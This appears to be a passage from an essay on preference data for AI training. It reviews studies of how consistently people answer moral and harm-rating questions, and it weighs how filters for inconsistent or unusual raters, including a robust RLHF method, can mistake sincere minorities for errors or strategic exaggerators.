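In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how much people's moral choices vary when nobody has anything to gain. In each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants made 60 choices about which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Six of the choices appeared in every session, with the patients and their characteristics reordered so that participants would be less likely to recognise them.

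When nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, participants gave the same answer at least 99% of the time. On cases that divided people, they departed from their own usual choice about 10% to 18% of the time. Someone who does so 14% of the time, a typical rate in the larger study, would give two different answers about 24% of the time if asked twice. The samples were small, with 19 people in one analysis and 52 in the other. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer on the repeated cases.

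Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the larger study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to revise it less than 2% of the time. Their unusual answers also took longer than their usual ones. Participants changed their answers most when the two patients were nearly equal by the participant's own standards, which Boerstler and colleagues estimated from all of that person's choices.

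*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 404 participants, found average rates of 6% to 20%. It also found a change that a developer could easily mistake for strategy. Over three to five sessions, some participants came to rely more on the characteristic that mattered most to them and less on the others. Someone learning to exaggerate would show the same pattern, as the students in Milan did when they moved towards the ends of the scale. But these participants had no outcome to influence. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they really thought, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone rarely show which.

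Strategic answers are especially easy to confuse with unstable ones on close questions, because honest people waver on such questions and, in an evenly split group, a few false answers can change the result.

### Why a strategist can look more consistent

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers compared each person's scores for identical or very similar items and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 36% of the pairs were inconsistent. In PRISM, the figure was 20% or about 55%, depending on which pairs they counted.

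Some of the contradictions were extreme. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and 0. The researchers sorted 44 cases in which someone had given conflicting scores to exactly the same reply. They judged that 25 had no real preference behind them, 14 reflected preferences made up on the spot, four came from confusion about the task, and one was a real but unsettled opinion. Strategy was not among the categories, and it would be an unlikely reason for giving conflicting scores to a reply to "Hello".

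To test whether inconsistency affects the overall result, they used a second measure on PluriHarms. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by how much that rater's scores varied across randomly chosen prompts. They counted raters with a low ratio as consistent.

The paper's main figures for the effect of removing inconsistent raters are based on this measure. Majority judgements reversed on 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by 13.2 points. The paper's appendix suggests smaller effects. There, 13.2 points is the gap between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much. The reversals come from simulated panels of five raters, in which the majority changed on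 17 prompts when the panels included only the more consistent half and on 11 when they included only the less consistent half. If the 18.6% combines both counts, removing inconsistent raters accounts for about three-fifths of it.

The consistent raters also judged the prompts more harmful, but that doesn't make their ratings more sincere. Suppose Karin wants a very cautious assistant and would honestly rate five prompts about self-harm at 30, 50, 60, 80 and 90. If she rates all five at 100 and everything else honestly, her ratio for that theme is zero, the best possible. An honest rater who distinguishes a request for a helpline from a request for methods gets a worse ratio. A developer who kept only the consistent raters would keep Karin's exaggeration and might discard the careful answers.

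Strategic answers can also be more consistent over time than sincere ones, because someone who has decided always to favour the stricter option never faces a close call. Boerstler and colleagues simulated participants who followed a fixed list of rules, and trained a separate model on each session's choices. In the larger study, models from different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed on 89% of possible cases, compared with 80% for real people. The simulated participants had no goals, but a strategist who followed rules as strictly would probably look more like them than like an honest person who wavers.

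Repeated questions are still useful for finding ratings that contain little information. They just can't show that a stable answer is a true one.

### Statements their authors may not support

One result in Gelauff's Polis study could look like evidence of strategy. For each statement a participant had written, he used the writer's votes on earlier statements to predict whether they would agree with their own. He based the prediction on how other people's votes on those earlier statements related to their votes on the new one. He had enough data for 6,980 statements, and for 1,289 of them (18.5%) he predicted that the writer would disagree.

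Some authors may have been acting strategically. An opponent of Uber, for instance, could write an extreme statement in its favour to make its supporters look unreasonable. But there are also innocent explanations. Polis automatically records authors as agreeing with their own statements, without asking them to vote. A participant might submit an opposing view because it was missing from the discussion, or to find out how many people held it.

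The predictions can also be wrong. People may write a statement because they disagree with their usual allies on that point, in which case their earlier votes would be a poor guide to their opinion. As a check, Gelauff made the same prediction for the next statement by somebody else that each author voted on. The predicted support for the author's own statement was higher, but only by 0.078 on a score that is positive for agreement and negative for disagreement. A method that barely distinguishes what people wrote from what Polis showed them next is weak evidence about any individual author. Asking authors to vote on their own statements would rule out prediction error as an explanation, although a strategist could still lie.

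### Filters that treat unusual answers as errors

Since developers can't easily identify insincere answers, they may want to filter out unusual ones instead. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) proposes a mild form of this for reward models. The method assumes that a few labels are corrupt, for reasons that include personal bias and lack of training. For each label, it can add a correction, δ, to the score of the output the rater chose. A penalty, λ, on each unit of correction keeps most corrections at zero, so only surprising labels get one.

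A sincere minority's answers can be surprising too. Suppose 70 out of 100 raters honestly prefer reply A to reply B, and the other 30 honestly prefer B. The ordinary RLHF formula estimates support for A at 70%. With λ set to 0.3, the best fit leaves the majority's labels alone, applies a correction to all 30 of the minority's labels and estimates support for A at 87%. The minority's labels are still in the data, but its estimated share is 13%, less than half its real size.

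Bukharin and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true scores if the number of corrupt labels grows more slowly than the dataset. The guarantee doesn't cover a minority that stays at 30% of raters however many the developer adds. On real data, the method applied corrections to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. The researchers checked a sample with the language model Claude 3, which agreed less often with the labels that had received corrections than with the rest. This suggests that those labels were unusual, but not that the raters were careless or dishonest.

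Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three filters that remove whole raters. They used two datasets whose creators had already identified spammers (people who answer without doing the task properly), partly from evidence such as failed attention checks. The filters often removed people who disagreed with the majority and left spammers in. Most spammers had rating patterns much like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, whereas many filters look for random answers.

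A filter for inconsistent answers would keep Karin's identical high ratings, while a filter for repeated answers would remove them, along with the ratings of anyone who sincerely believes that every prompt deserves 100. Fleisig and colleagues found that filtering worked best when it removed fewer than 5% of raters. When it removed more, the average answer moved away from the genuine raters' average. On one of the two datasets, no filter classified people more accurately than assuming that nobody was a spammer.

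A developer can try to estimate each group's opinion separately, so that disagreement between groups doesn't count as error. *NUTMEG* (2025) tests a method of this kind on simulated data. Its estimates of the minority's opinion became less accurate as spam increased. Smaller groups also needed more ratings per item, partly because a random selection of raters often includes nobody from a small group. If a group makes up 10% of the raters and three random raters judge each item, about 73% of items get nobody from that group. With 15 raters per item, about 21% still get nobody.

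### The cost of each mistake

If a developer keeps every answer, exaggerators have more influence than honest participants, but removing suspicious answers silences some people who meant what they said. Even a fairly good test can flag more honest people than exaggerators. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 participants exaggerate, and a test flags 80% of them and 10% of everyone else. It would flag 40 exaggerators and 95 honest people.

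Removing answers can also distort the result more than the lies did. Suppose 900 people give honest answers that average 5, and another 100 write 10. If half of those 100 want 10 and half want 7, the true average is 5.35. Keeping all the tens gives 5.5, and removing them gives 5. Removing them brings the average closer to the truth only if more than five out of six of the tens are exaggerations. Even then, it leaves out the people who really want 10.

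The two kinds of people also respond differently to a filter. If Karin learns that the developer discards answers of 10, she can write 9. Jonas can keep his influence only if he misreports too.
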